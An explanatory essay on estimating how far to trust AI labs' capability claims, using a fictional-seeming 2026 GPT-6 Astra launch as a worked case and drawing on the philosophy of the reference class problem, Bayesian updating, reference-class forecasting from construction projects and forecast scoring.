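# Choosing reference classes to judge an AI lab's capability claims

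## What exactly is being judged when a lab announces a capability?

AI labs are the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. When a lab finishes a model, it usually publishes an announcement and a longer technical document called a system card. Both contain capability claims, which are statements about what the model can do. Customers, investors, journalists and governments act on these claims, often within days and mostly without a chance to test the model first, so they have to decide how far to believe them.

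One way to start judging a capability claim is to check how often similar claims proved true. If eight in ten did, 80% is a reasonable starting estimate for the next one. But counting past claims as true or false requires first settling what each one meant, and a typical launch post mixes statements of very different strength in a single paragraph.

### Why outsiders often cannot check

The simplest obstacle to judging a capability claim is lack of access to the model. In September 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale but kept Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Earlier that year it had judged a model so disruptive that it gave only a handful of organisations access. A public version followed less than three months later, according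 to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Until then, everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's account and whatever those organisations chose to say.

A lab's tests may be private even when the model is on sale. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post of 3 September 2026 for its new model, includes scores on in-house tests of database migration, data science, design and hallucination (a model's habit of stating falsehoods as fact). In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers who had checked the system card and found that OpenAI left out even the number of items in the hallucination test, so a reader cannot tell whether a rate of 4.2% means one failure in 24 or 42 in 1,000.

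The judgment also covers the test setup behind a score: the prompts, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and model version. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 public results on 5,816 models and looked for the few settings needed to rerun a test, such as the maximum answer length. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. For 180 pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), there was both a first-party result, from the developer, and a third-party result, from someone else. Developers had reported 0.0% of the basic settings and third parties 16.6%. For 98.2% of all pairings, only one party had reported anything, so there was no second result to compare. Some settings may be in documents that the project did not collect, but a reader in a hurry will not find them there.

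A model can also score highly because it memorized test questions. Most developers do not track or disclose whether the test questions were in the model's training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### One announcement, three claims

OpenAI opened its Astra post by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". It also said that Astra was state-of-the-art in six areas, from computer use to professional work, and scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. At a press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means a machine with the full range of human abilities.

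The 99.9% is a specific claim, meaning a measurable one, in this case a score under a stated setup. "State-of-the-art" is a comparison with rivals. "Most intelligent" and "the AGI era" are headline claims, broad conclusions that the company drew from its measurements.

The specific claim is sound. ARC Prize, the foundation that owns the benchmark, ran the tests itself and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra reached 99.9% with a harness (the software around a model that controls its tools and memory) that preserves the model's private reasoning between moves. With the foundation's standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, the best score was 62.7%. OpenAI mentioned its choice of harness in a footnote. The company had studied the effect on its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*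 traces much of that model's confusion to a harness that discarded all private reasoning after every action.

The comparison with other models is weaker. OpenAI's table gives Astra 99.9% and Sol 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The table has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Anthropic's Fable models, and the blogger Simon Willison also noticed that Fable 5's was missing. It lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, but according to The Next Web that model cleared every level once Nvidia had built a harness for it. Fable 5.1 is ahead of Astra elsewhere in the table, by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, and by 65.7 to 61.2 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Astra leads on research mathematics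 and command-line computing tasks.

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in capability, but wrote in the same post, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games in ARC Prize's benchmark have fixed rules and closed goals, and the foundation said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

A lab can also reach a fair conclusion from a poor comparison. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, July 2024) discusses Anthropic's launch of Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic compared the model's scores with those of the original GPT-4 from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released the stronger GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which both had been tested. Yet Chan, who had used all of these models, thought Claude 3 was slightly better than anything in the GPT-4 family at the time.

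*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a given textbook, from a construct, which cannot, such as mathematical reasoning. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it is reasonable to expect that it can also solve linear algebra exercises. The same result gives much weaker support for the claim that it reasons like a human expert, because expert reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which the olympiad barely tests. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that more abstract conclusions depend on more conditions, each of which may fail. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) advises policymakers to ask what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

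### Writing a resolution rule

A resolution rule states in advance what would count as a claim being true or false. For AI claims, it should settle four things, each of which has caused trouble in practice.

The model version matters because one name can cover several models. In 2025 Meta faced reports that its Llama 4 scores came from an internal version rather than the released one. Meta denied them, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. The setup also matters, as Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores show. The threshold should allow for noise, since OpenAI itself told Forlini that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points. The date matters because scores get revised. Within about a day of the Astra launch, OpenAI changed the mathematics score it listed for Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Artificial Analysis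 rebuilt its index in the same week, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 9 September that Astra and Fable 5.1 were level at 53 on the new version.

Rules for the three Astra claims might look like this:

| Claim | Model and setup | Threshold and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific: 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra as launched; ARC Prize runs the test with the harness that preserves reasoning, at any effort level | At least 95%, published by 30 September 2026 | True: 96.7% to 99.9% across six effort levels |
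| Comparison: ahead of every rival | Astra and all rival models on general sale, each at its highest effort, on the Artificial Analysis general index | At least 2 points ahead on 9 September 2026 | False: level with Fable 5.1 |
| Headline: "most intelligent" | One third-party test for each of OpenAI's six areas, chosen before anyone looks at the scores; rivals as of launch day | Astra first on at least five of six by 31 December 2026 | Depends on the six tests |

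The comparison rule is lenient because it requires only a better average. Oh (2026) argues in *Position* that "state-of-the-art" also suggests to most readers that the gap is large enough to matter, that the model wins on most tasks, and that its lead does not depend on a few favourable datasets. Oh examined pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the pairs, the model with the better average failed at least one of these tests, for instance because it won on no more than 60% of the tasks, or because dropping a fifth of the datasets or fewer reversed the order.

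Nobody can measure "most intelligent" directly, so whoever writes the rule for judging the headline has to choose a substitute. Two careful people may choose different substitutes, and can then give the headline different probabilities even if they agree on all the facts.

### Kinds of claim and kinds of outcome

The evidence that could settle a claim depends on the kind of claim. A benchmark score measures performance on a fixed set of tasks, and checking it means repeating the run under the same setup.

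An independently checkable result can be verified without access to the model. Along with Astra, OpenAI published a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, improving on the previous bound of 240. Mathematicians can check the proof line by line, but it doesn't show how much Astra contributed (OpenAI wrote that it "helped establish" the bound) or how many other problems Astra tried and failed to solve.

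A demonstration shows the model succeeding at a task, such as filling in a form or building a game in a video. It establishes that the model did the task at least once, which is sometimes remarkable enough, but it gives no failure rate. The clips in the Astra post are edited excerpts, according to a footnote there.

Claims about performance on real work are what most customers care about, and they are hard to pin down. OpenAI promised "a step change in professional work" and printed praise from business customers. Artificial Analysis found a mixed picture on its own imitations of office work. Compared with Sol, Astra gained about 90 points on projects lasting several weeks and lost about 45 on a set of shorter tasks from 44 occupations. (The points are Elo ratings, which testers compute from head-to-head comparisons.)

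Last, a lab may forecast a future capability, which can't be tested on the day of the announcement. Whether anyone can judge the forecast later depends on its wording. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026), which deals with firms about to sell shares to the public, includes the company statement "We expect intense competition to continue". That statement has no threshold or date, so nobody could ever mark it false. A lab's remark that its models will "soon" do an engineer's job has the same defect.

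A claim of any kind can hold up, be true but narrower than it sounded, mislead, or be false. OpenAI's reported score of 57.9% for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, held up when Artificial Analysis measured 59% in one setup and 56% in another. The claim that Astra matched people on ARC-AGI-3 was true, but only in small games with fixed rules and with its reasoning preserved between moves. A claim is misleading if its parts are accurate but it leaves an ordinary reader with a wrong belief. For example, setting 99.9% beside 7.8% suggests a gain of 92 points, but the gain is 55 points when both scores come from the same harness. For part of the day after launch, OpenAI's post gave a false hallucination rate of 2% for Astra, which the company then changed back to 4.2%.

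Deciding whether a claim is "narrower" or "misleading" takes judgement, and the choice affects any later count. Suppose that of ten claims, five held up, three were narrower than they sounded, one was misleading and one was false. The success rate is 50% if only the five that held up count as true, and 80% if the three narrower ones count as well. Anyone who quotes such a rate needs to say which claims they counted as true.

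### From past cases to a probability

To define the remaining terms, suppose a builder promises to finish a kitchen by June, and 12 of the builder's last 20 kitchens were ready on time. Those 20 jobs are the reference class, the past cases that the customer treats as similar to this one. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome of interest occurred, here 60%. For AI claims, it is the share that held up. The prior is the probability the customer gives to the promise before counting any evidence about this particular kitchen, and the base rate is a natural choice for it. Such probabilities deserve trust if they are calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the promises given a 60% probability are kept.

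Then evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say an independent tester confirms a lab's score. Such a confirmation might come 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false, since the tester may repeat the lab's mistake. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

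posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A prior of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 3 gives 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

The same confirmation raises a prior of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, only to odds of 3 to 4, about 43%. Evidence that is equally probable whether or not the claim is true has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. A confident tone in a launch post comes close to that, because labs write confidently about strong and weak models alike. The same evidence can also have different ratios for different claims. ARC Prize's own run of Astra greatly raises the odds that the 99.9% was real, but raises the odds of an "AGI era" much less.

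## Why is there no single correct reference class?

The customer who gave the kitchen builder a 60% chance of finishing by June chose the builder's last 20 kitchens as the reference class. The customer could also have chosen every kitchen fitted in the town last year, only the builder's large kitchens, or only those due in June. The new kitchen belonged to all of these classes, and each would probably have had a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The English logician John Venn set it out in 1866, and nobody has found a general solution.

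### One man in several classes

Venn imagined a man of fifty, John Smith, and asked how likely he was to live to sixty-one. Venn supposed that eight in ten men of fifty live that long. But Smith has many other attributes. He may have consumption (tuberculosis) or come from a cold climate, and each attribute puts him in another class with its own death rate. Venn argued that nothing about Smith himself makes one of these classes the correct one.

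Venn thought the difficulty was mild when the classes are nested, since all Englishmen are men and all men are animals. He preferred the class whose members resemble Smith in the most respects, as long as it contains enough people to give a stable average.

The difficulty is worse when the classes overlap but neither contains the other. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and benefits nine out of ten consumptives, and that Smith is a consumptive Englishman. Both statistics could be true whether nearly all consumptive English people die there or nearly all recover. Venn admitted that anyone forced to decide would go by the consumption, because it affects a man's health more than his birthplace does. That reason comes from medical knowledge, which the two statistics don't contain.

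### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the problem its standard form in 1949. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) quotes his statement that a thing "may be incorporated in many reference classes, from which different probabilities will result". Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

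This sounds right for an AI lab's claims, since a lab's new claim on a benchmark resembles its earlier claims on that benchmark more closely than it resembles a typical technology company's claims. The difficulty is with the word "reliable". The counts below are invented, and the last column gives a 95% confidence interval for each, which is roughly the range of underlying rates compatible with that count.

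| Reference class | Claims | Held up | Base rate | Compatible rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable product claims by technology companies | 400 | 240 | 60% | 55% to 65% |
| Benchmark claims by AI labs | 60 | 48 | 80% | 68% to 88% |
| This lab's claims on this benchmark | 4 | 2 | 50% | 15% to 85% |

Each class in the table contains cases more like the new claim than the class above it, but fewer of them. The random error in a rate shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes four times as many cases. With only four claims, a lab that is usually right and one that is usually wrong could have the same record.

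Adding details eventually leaves a class with one member, the new claim itself. Its base rate is 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which until someone checks the claim. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, points out that if we always preferred the narrower class, we would have to use this one-member class instead of any useful one. So the advice to prefer narrower classes only works for someone who has already decided how many cases are enough, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify that number.

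### Homogeneous classes

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed that a class is narrow enough when it is "objectively homogeneous", meaning that no further division changes the rate. Tosses of a fair coin form such a class, because about half will be heads even if we look only at every third toss, or only at tosses that follow a head. AI labs' claims do not, because dividing them into specific and headline claims would almost certainly change the rate.

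Salmon's definition is clear, but nobody can apply it. Roth and Tolbert (2025) note in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that it covers every possible way of dividing the class, which no finite amount of data can check. Also, whether a finished model's score can be reproduced is largely settled by launch day, so some division, known or unknown, already separates the claims that will hold up from those that will not. In a truly homogeneous class, either all the claims would hold up or none would, so finding that class would amount to checking the claim.

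### Kyburg's rules

The American philosopher Henry Kyburg set out three rules for choosing between the available reference classes in *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* (Kyburg, 2013), a paper from the late 1980s that went online in 2013.

The subset principle is close to Reichenbach's advice. If half the balls in a room are black, but a particular ball is in an urn where 80% are black, the figure to use for that ball is 80%.

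Under the Bayesian principle, the probability depends on how someone picked the case. Kyburg's room holds 100 balls, 50 of them black. Nine urns each contain four black balls and one white, and a tenth contains the other 55 balls, of which 14 are black. Someone who picks a ball at random from the whole room has a 50% chance of getting a black one. Someone who picks an urn at random, and then a ball at random from it, has a chance of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 14/55, or about 74.5%. If the urns were labs and the black balls were claims that held up, half of all claims would hold up, but a reader who picked a lab at random and then one of its claims at random would be right to expect about a 75% chance that the claim held up.

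Under the supersample principle, a larger sample replaces any smaller one it contains, so a reader who knows how 50 of a lab's claims turned out cannot base the estimate on a favourite 20 of them.

Kyburg also allowed rates to be ranges. *Computing Reference Classes* (2013), Ronald Loui's 1986 workshop paper on how to compute Kyburg's choices, gives the rule that the narrower class takes precedence unless its range contains the whole range of the wider one. This rules out the one-member class, since its range is 0% to 100%. Small differences in the ranges can change the result, though. In the invented table, the range is 15% to 85% for the lab's four claims and 68% to 88% for all AI labs' benchmark claims. The four claims take precedence because their range ends three points too low to contain the other. If the wider class had a range of 66% to 84%, it would take precedence instead.

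Kyburg's rules, like Venn's, do not settle which reference class to use when two overlapping groups have different rates and there is no data on the overlap. In Kyburg's example, 90% of Quakers and 20% of Republicans are pacifists, and a person is both a Quaker and a Republican. Neither group is part of the other, and without a count of Republican Quakers, the share of pacifists among them could be anything from 0% to 100%. Kyburg thought there were ways to do better in some cases, but that "no completely general procedure seems credible". Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg (2013), in *A Modification to Evidential Probability*, acknowledge that such conflicts had been a problem for Kyburg's system, and *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* makes the same criticism of reference-class theories generally. An outsider faces the same conflict when a lab's claims usually hold up, claims of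 "human-level" performance usually do not, and nobody has counted how many of this lab's human-level claims held up.

### Calculating an answer from two conflicting classes

Reichenbach held that nothing follows in such a case and that the only remedy is to collect data on the overlap. That is no help to someone who must choose a model this week. Thorn argues that an estimate is often possible anyway. In his example, Robert lives in a south-facing flat, and 60% of people in the building's south-facing flats own cars. He also lives on the third floor, where 40% do. Thorn pairs each south-facing resident with each third-floor resident and keeps only the pairs in which both own cars or neither does. Robert paired with himself is one of these pairs. If the two rates are r₁ and r₂, the share of the remaining pairs who own cars is:

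r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

For Robert, the formula gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.24), or 50%. For Kyburg's Republican Quaker, it gives 69%. Thorn counts the class of pairs as more specific than either original class, so Reichenbach's preference for specific classes applies to it.

The formula is less convincing when both rates are high. Suppose 80% of all lab claims hold up, and the rate is also 80% for this lab and for this benchmark. Knowing the lab and the benchmark adds nothing, yet the formula gives 94% because it in effect counts the general rate twice. Any method of combining classes, including a simple average, needs an assumption about how they are related, and that assumption can't be derived from the two rates alone.

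### Changing the meaning of probability

So far, a probability has meant a frequency in a class. Using another definition may not solve the problem. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that versions of the other main accounts of probability have the same problem.

On the classical account, a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones, so it depends on how someone lists the cases. If the list is "holds up" and "does not hold up", a claim has a one in two chance of holding up, but if the list is "holds up", "is narrower than it sounded", "misleads" and "is false", the chance is one in four.

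On the logical account, a probability measures how strongly evidence supports a statement. A lab's capability claim may therefore have strong support given the lab's record and weak support given the benchmark's record. Combining all the evidence does not solve the problem, because someone still has to decide how much support it gives together, and logic alone does not determine that.

On the propensity account, a probability is the tendency of certain conditions to produce an outcome, and someone has to specify the conditions. GPT-6 Astra has a strong tendency to score above 95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserves its reasoning, but apparently almost no such tendency with the standard harness.

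Subjectivists define probability as a person's degree of belief. The strictest of them, such as Bruno de Finetti, required only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. Devanesan notes that someone could then be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as they gave a 1% chance to its not exploding. If beliefs must also fit the known frequencies, the believer has to choose which reference class's frequencies to fit. Hájek called the accounts that escape the reference class problem "no-theory" theories, because they don't explain clearly why anyone should act on a probability.

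Hájek proposed treating conditional probability, the probability of A given B, as basic. Textbooks usually start with plain probabilities and define it as P(A and B) / P(B). On his account, Smith has no unconditional chance of surviving in Madeira, only a chance given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive. Both can be correct without contradicting each other.

That removes what Hájek called the metaphysical part of the problem, which is the question of which probability is the real one. He conceded that an epistemological part remains, because someone who has to act still needs to know which condition to use.

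### When someone needs one number

Devanesan was replying to the philosopher Jonathan Fuller, who had suggested that doctors treat a patient's risk as a degree of belief. Devanesan answers that a degree of belief should reflect everything the doctor knows about the patient, and there is usually no frequency for a class defined by all of that. If a patient takes two drugs and the doctor knows the effect of each, the effects may still add up, cancel out or do harm together. Devanesan sees no rational way to arrive at a probability without some evidence about how the drugs interact. He does not conclude that people should give up on estimates for single cases, since nobody could then safely leave the house, but he thinks the doctor needs knowledge of causes.

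Venn grouped people by the condition of their lungs rather than their birthplace because he knew something about disease. Similarly, someone who knows how much the harness changed Astra's score has good reason to group claims about AI by test setup before grouping them by launch month.

Sometimes the choice of class doesn't affect the decision. The three classes in the invented table have rates of 60%, 80% and 50%. If a company would run a trial of the new model at any probability above 30%, it would run the trial whichever class it chose. If its threshold were 70%, only the 80% class would lead to a trial, so the company would have to defend its choice of class or gather more evidence.

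### Choosing a class as statisticians choose a curve

In court, each side has an interest in which reference class is used. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) describes a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants her background risk to look low, so she may propose women under fifty with no family history of cancer as the class. The defendant will stress that she smokes or takes hormone supplements. No competent lawyer would propose an obviously irrelevant class, such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, so the jury has to choose between classes that are both plausible.

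Cheng treats the choice as model selection, the statistical task of deciding how complicated a formula to fit to data. A straight line may miss a real pattern, while a very wavy curve passes close to every point but also follows random noise, so it predicts new points badly. Cheng argues that a class that is too wide is like the line, and one that is too narrow is like the wavy curve. Courts could compare classes using existing statistical scoring methods that balance fit against complexity.

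A widely used score is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of rates estimated from the data, and L is the probability of the observed results if those rates are right. A lower AIC is better. Suppose that 45 of 60 claims held up, 13 of 20 from one lab and 32 of 40 from all the others. A single rate of 75% has an AIC of 69.5, and separate rates of 65% and 80% have an AIC of 69.9, so the AIC slightly favours grouping the labs together. With twice as many claims and the same rates, the AIC is 137.0 for the single rate and 135.9 for separate rates, so it favours judging the lab by its own record. The AIC gives a definite answer to the question Reichenbach left open, but other scoring methods penalise complexity differently and may switch to separate rates at a different number of claims.

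Cheng acknowledges that the method only compares classes people have proposed, and that nobody knows how to find the best possible one. This is enough for a court, where each side proposes a class and the jury needs only to pick the better. A reader judging a launch post alone has to propose the classes an opponent would, as well as their own. The scores also need data on each class, so they cannot be used for an overlap between classes if nobody has counted the cases in it.

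### Many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert distinguish making one prediction from making thousands. They illustrate the single case with a philosophers' example about a rodeo, where only 10 of 1,000 people paid to get in. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former scout. The chance that he did not pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether the reference class is everyone there, the scouts or the Canadians. He is the only Canadian scout there, so statistics cannot settle his case.

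An insurer or a hospital, however, uses a model that gives a probability for everyone. It can make the model consistent with many overlapping classes at once, so that the average prediction for smokers matches the actual rate among smokers, and likewise for women, diabetics and so on. Two models could both pass these checks and still disagree about many people. Roth and Tolbert show how to use the disagreement itself as a new reference class:

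1. Collect all the cases on which the two models differ by more than some tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.
2. Divide them into the cases where model A gives the higher probability and the cases where model B does, and keep the larger group.
3. Count how often the outcome occurred in that group. The two models' average predictions there differ by more than 5 points, so at least one of them must be off by more than 2.5.
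4. Correct that model for that group, which reduces its average squared error, and start again.

The squared error can't fall below zero, so the procedure has to stop. The models then agree closely on nearly all cases, and both are at least as accurate as before. Roth and Tolbert calculate that bringing two fairly good models within 5 points of each other on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, takes up to 34,000 cases.

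There are too few lab claims for this. Someone who gives every claim a 70% chance, when 70% do hold up, has an average squared error of 0.21, about double the figure that Roth and Tolbert assume. With that error, their formula puts the number of claims needed at about 49,000. The number falls to about 4,300 if the models need only come within 10 points of each other on 90% of claims, and to about 380 for 20 points on 80% of claims. The formula leaves out constant factors, so these are only orders of magnitude. The *Evaluation Cards* project found only 180 model-benchmark pairs with both a first-party and a third-party result. Headline claims are rarer still, and harder to mark true or false.

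The mathematical guarantee also requires the cases to be independent draws from a stable population. But a single launch post can contain dozens of claims that may share the same flaw, and both models and benchmarks change within months. More outside reruns of published scores would help with specific claims, but the guarantee would still cover only most claims, and the one a reader cares about might be an exception.

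### Reference class tennis

If several classes are defensible, each side in an argument can choose the one that suits it. A lab's admirer cites benchmark scores that outside testers have reproduced, and a sceptic replies with promises that technology companies broke. This is called "reference class tennis". *inside outside view*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, traces the phrase to a dispute between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Hanson wanted to forecast the future of technology with the outside view, which means estimating from how similar cases turned out.

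The disagreement goes back at least to a mailing-list exchange about when advanced AI would arrive. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) objected that people tend to pick analogies after they have "already decided what the results ought to be". He also thought an outside view needs past cases so similar that they are nearly independent draws from one population. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing set no such condition. Yudkowsky's objection is strong for the arrival of advanced AI, which has never happened before, but weaker for benchmark scores, which labs publish every month and others can rerun.

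Venn imagined an insurance office that charged one premium to English people going to Madeira and a lower one to consumptives. Consumptive English customers who learned of the difference would all sign up as consumptives. Deaths among the remaining English customers would then rise, because those most likely to do well had left the group, and the old statistics would no longer hold. Labs may behave in the same way. If outsiders trust scores on a certain benchmark, a lab has a reason to base its weakest claims on that benchmark, and the benchmark's good record will not last.

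People who choose a reference class after seeing the rates can disagree widely even when the classes have the same true rate. Suppose five separate classes contain 21 claims each, and the true rate in all of them is 70%. By chance alone, the highest of the five observed rates will be about 80% on average, and the lowest a little under 60%. An admirer of the lab could quote the highest and a sceptic the lowest. Both would be quoting real counts, yet they could be more than 20 points apart.

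Forecasters can avoid picking a class for the rate it gives by naming the classes before looking up their rates. Bent Flyvbjerg's method for forecasting the costs of large construction projects also begins by choosing a class, so that choice needs to be made in advance too. For a lab's claim, the forecaster writes down, as in a resolution rule, which past claims belong to each class, why they resemble the new one, how many cases are enough, and whether a claim that proved narrower than it sounded counts as true.

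Naming reference classes before looking up their rates does not make them the right ones, and two careful people may still name different classes. It also protects less against bias when the forecaster has followed the field for years and already has a fair idea of which classes have high rates. Such a forecaster can ask an admirer and a sceptic of the lab to name one class each, then publish both rates, whatever they are.

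## When does forecasting from past cases work, and when does it fail?

Reference-class forecasting means predicting an outcome from how similar past cases turned out. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s. Most of the evidence on its accuracy comes from construction projects and political forecasting tournaments, where the frequencies of outcomes change slowly. The method has failed most visibly in AI, where those frequencies change quickly.

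### Kahneman's curriculum project

About fifty years ago Kahneman was writing a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making with a group of teachers and academics in Israel. Each member separately wrote down how long the group would need to finish, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar groups had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken roughly seven to ten years. He also rated this group slightly below average.

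The group carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result. In a 2023 interview reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman said of the expert's answer, "idiotically, I didn't act on it".

The expert already knew about the other groups but had not used that knowledge in his own estimate. He had estimated from the plan and its details, which Kahneman and Tversky called taking the inside view. This usually leads to what they called the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate the time, cost and risk of their own plans and overestimate the benefits. Their remedy is to take the outside view, which means estimating from the record of similar cases.

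Asking people about past results can improve their forecasts even when they already know those results. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes an experiment with new college students, who on average expected to do better than 84% of their peers. Researchers first asked a second group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and this group's ratings were 20% lower, though still overconfident.

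### Flyvbjerg's three steps

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the planning of large projects, turned the idea into a procedure for public works. The forecaster:

1. chooses a class of past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough for the projects to be comparable;
2. finds out what happened in each one, and from that the distribution of outcomes, such as the percentage by which costs exceeded the forecast;
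3. places the new project in that distribution.

The record of past cases already includes the effects of strikes and bad ground, so the forecaster does not try to foresee particular events like these. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than planners forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. These forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

The third step depends on how much risk the funder accepts. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites Flyvbjerg's later figures for rail. A planner who wants an even chance of staying within budget has to add 40% to the estimate, and one who wants a 90% chance has to add 68%, so a line estimated at £1 billion needs a budget of £1.4 billion or £1.68 billion. A capability claim with a resolution rule is simpler. It can only be true or false, so its distribution is a single number,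 the base rate.

Flyvbjerg argues that poor data cannot explain the overruns, since random errors would average out near zero and shrink as methods improved. He blames optimism and, where projects compete for money, deliberate understatement. The British government adopted his method for large transport projects in 2004. Other researchers disagree with his diagnosis and put more weight on complexity and honest error.

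### The evidence from construction

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on forecasting from past cases. Most of the comparisons favour the method, but many have weak designs.

One of the larger tests used 420 public buildings in Turkey. Adjusting the original cost estimates by the reference class's record brought them closer to the final costs. The gain was greatest before the design stage. Once a detailed design existed, statistical models that used it did better than reference-class forecasting. In another study, of 107 projects, reference-class forecasting was more accurate than Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer generates thousands of random versions of a project. But the reference-class forecasts were for British projects and the simulations were for American ones, so differences between the countries could explain the result.

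A third study tested four reference classes on the same construction work, ranging from all construction projects to office finishing alone. Forecasting from past cases beat the other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

Forecasting from past cases does not always help. A researcher who spent years following a Danish public project worth billions of kroner found that the method did not improve its cost estimates. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no urgent need for the method because the road administration's forecasts were already good. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that it would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain. Someone who applies a low base rate to every lab's claims will likewise dismiss some true claims along with the false ones.

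The review also cites a 2017 literature survey that found no experimental, statistically validated research on the method outside engineering, so applying it to AI labs' claims goes beyond that evidence. The best support for using the base rate as a prior and then updating on evidence about the case comes from a study of simulated decisions, in which the combined forecast had a smaller error than either the reference class or the detailed model alone.

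### Scoring a forecast

To compare forecasting methods, researchers need to score probabilities. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance is not proved wrong when it fails to happen, so one case reveals little. Over many cases, researchers can check whether the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims given a 70% chance prove true. But calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster can pass it by giving every claim the overall base rate.

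The Brier score also rewards telling the cases apart. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, averaged over all questions. Lower is better. Suppose that 14 of 20 claims hold up, and three people forecast them:

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% to all 20 | Yes | 0.21 |
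| Ben | 90% to ten claims, of which nine held up; 50% to the other ten, of which five held up | Yes | 0.17 |
| Cleo | 95% to all 20 | No | 0.27 |

Ana knows only the base rate. Ben knows the base rates of two narrower classes and scores better. Cleo is right more often than wrong, but she would have scored better by answering 50% every time, which always scores 0.25. Confident errors carry a heavy penalty, and each of Cleo's six misses scores 0.9025 (0.95 squared).

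*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, gives scores on a benchmark of real questions. The median answer of superforecasters, people researchers had picked for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, scored 0.111, while the general public's median scored 0.145.

### What forecasting tournaments found

Most of the tournament evidence comes from contests that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. In the first, which ran for four years, volunteers gave probability forecasts on 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date.

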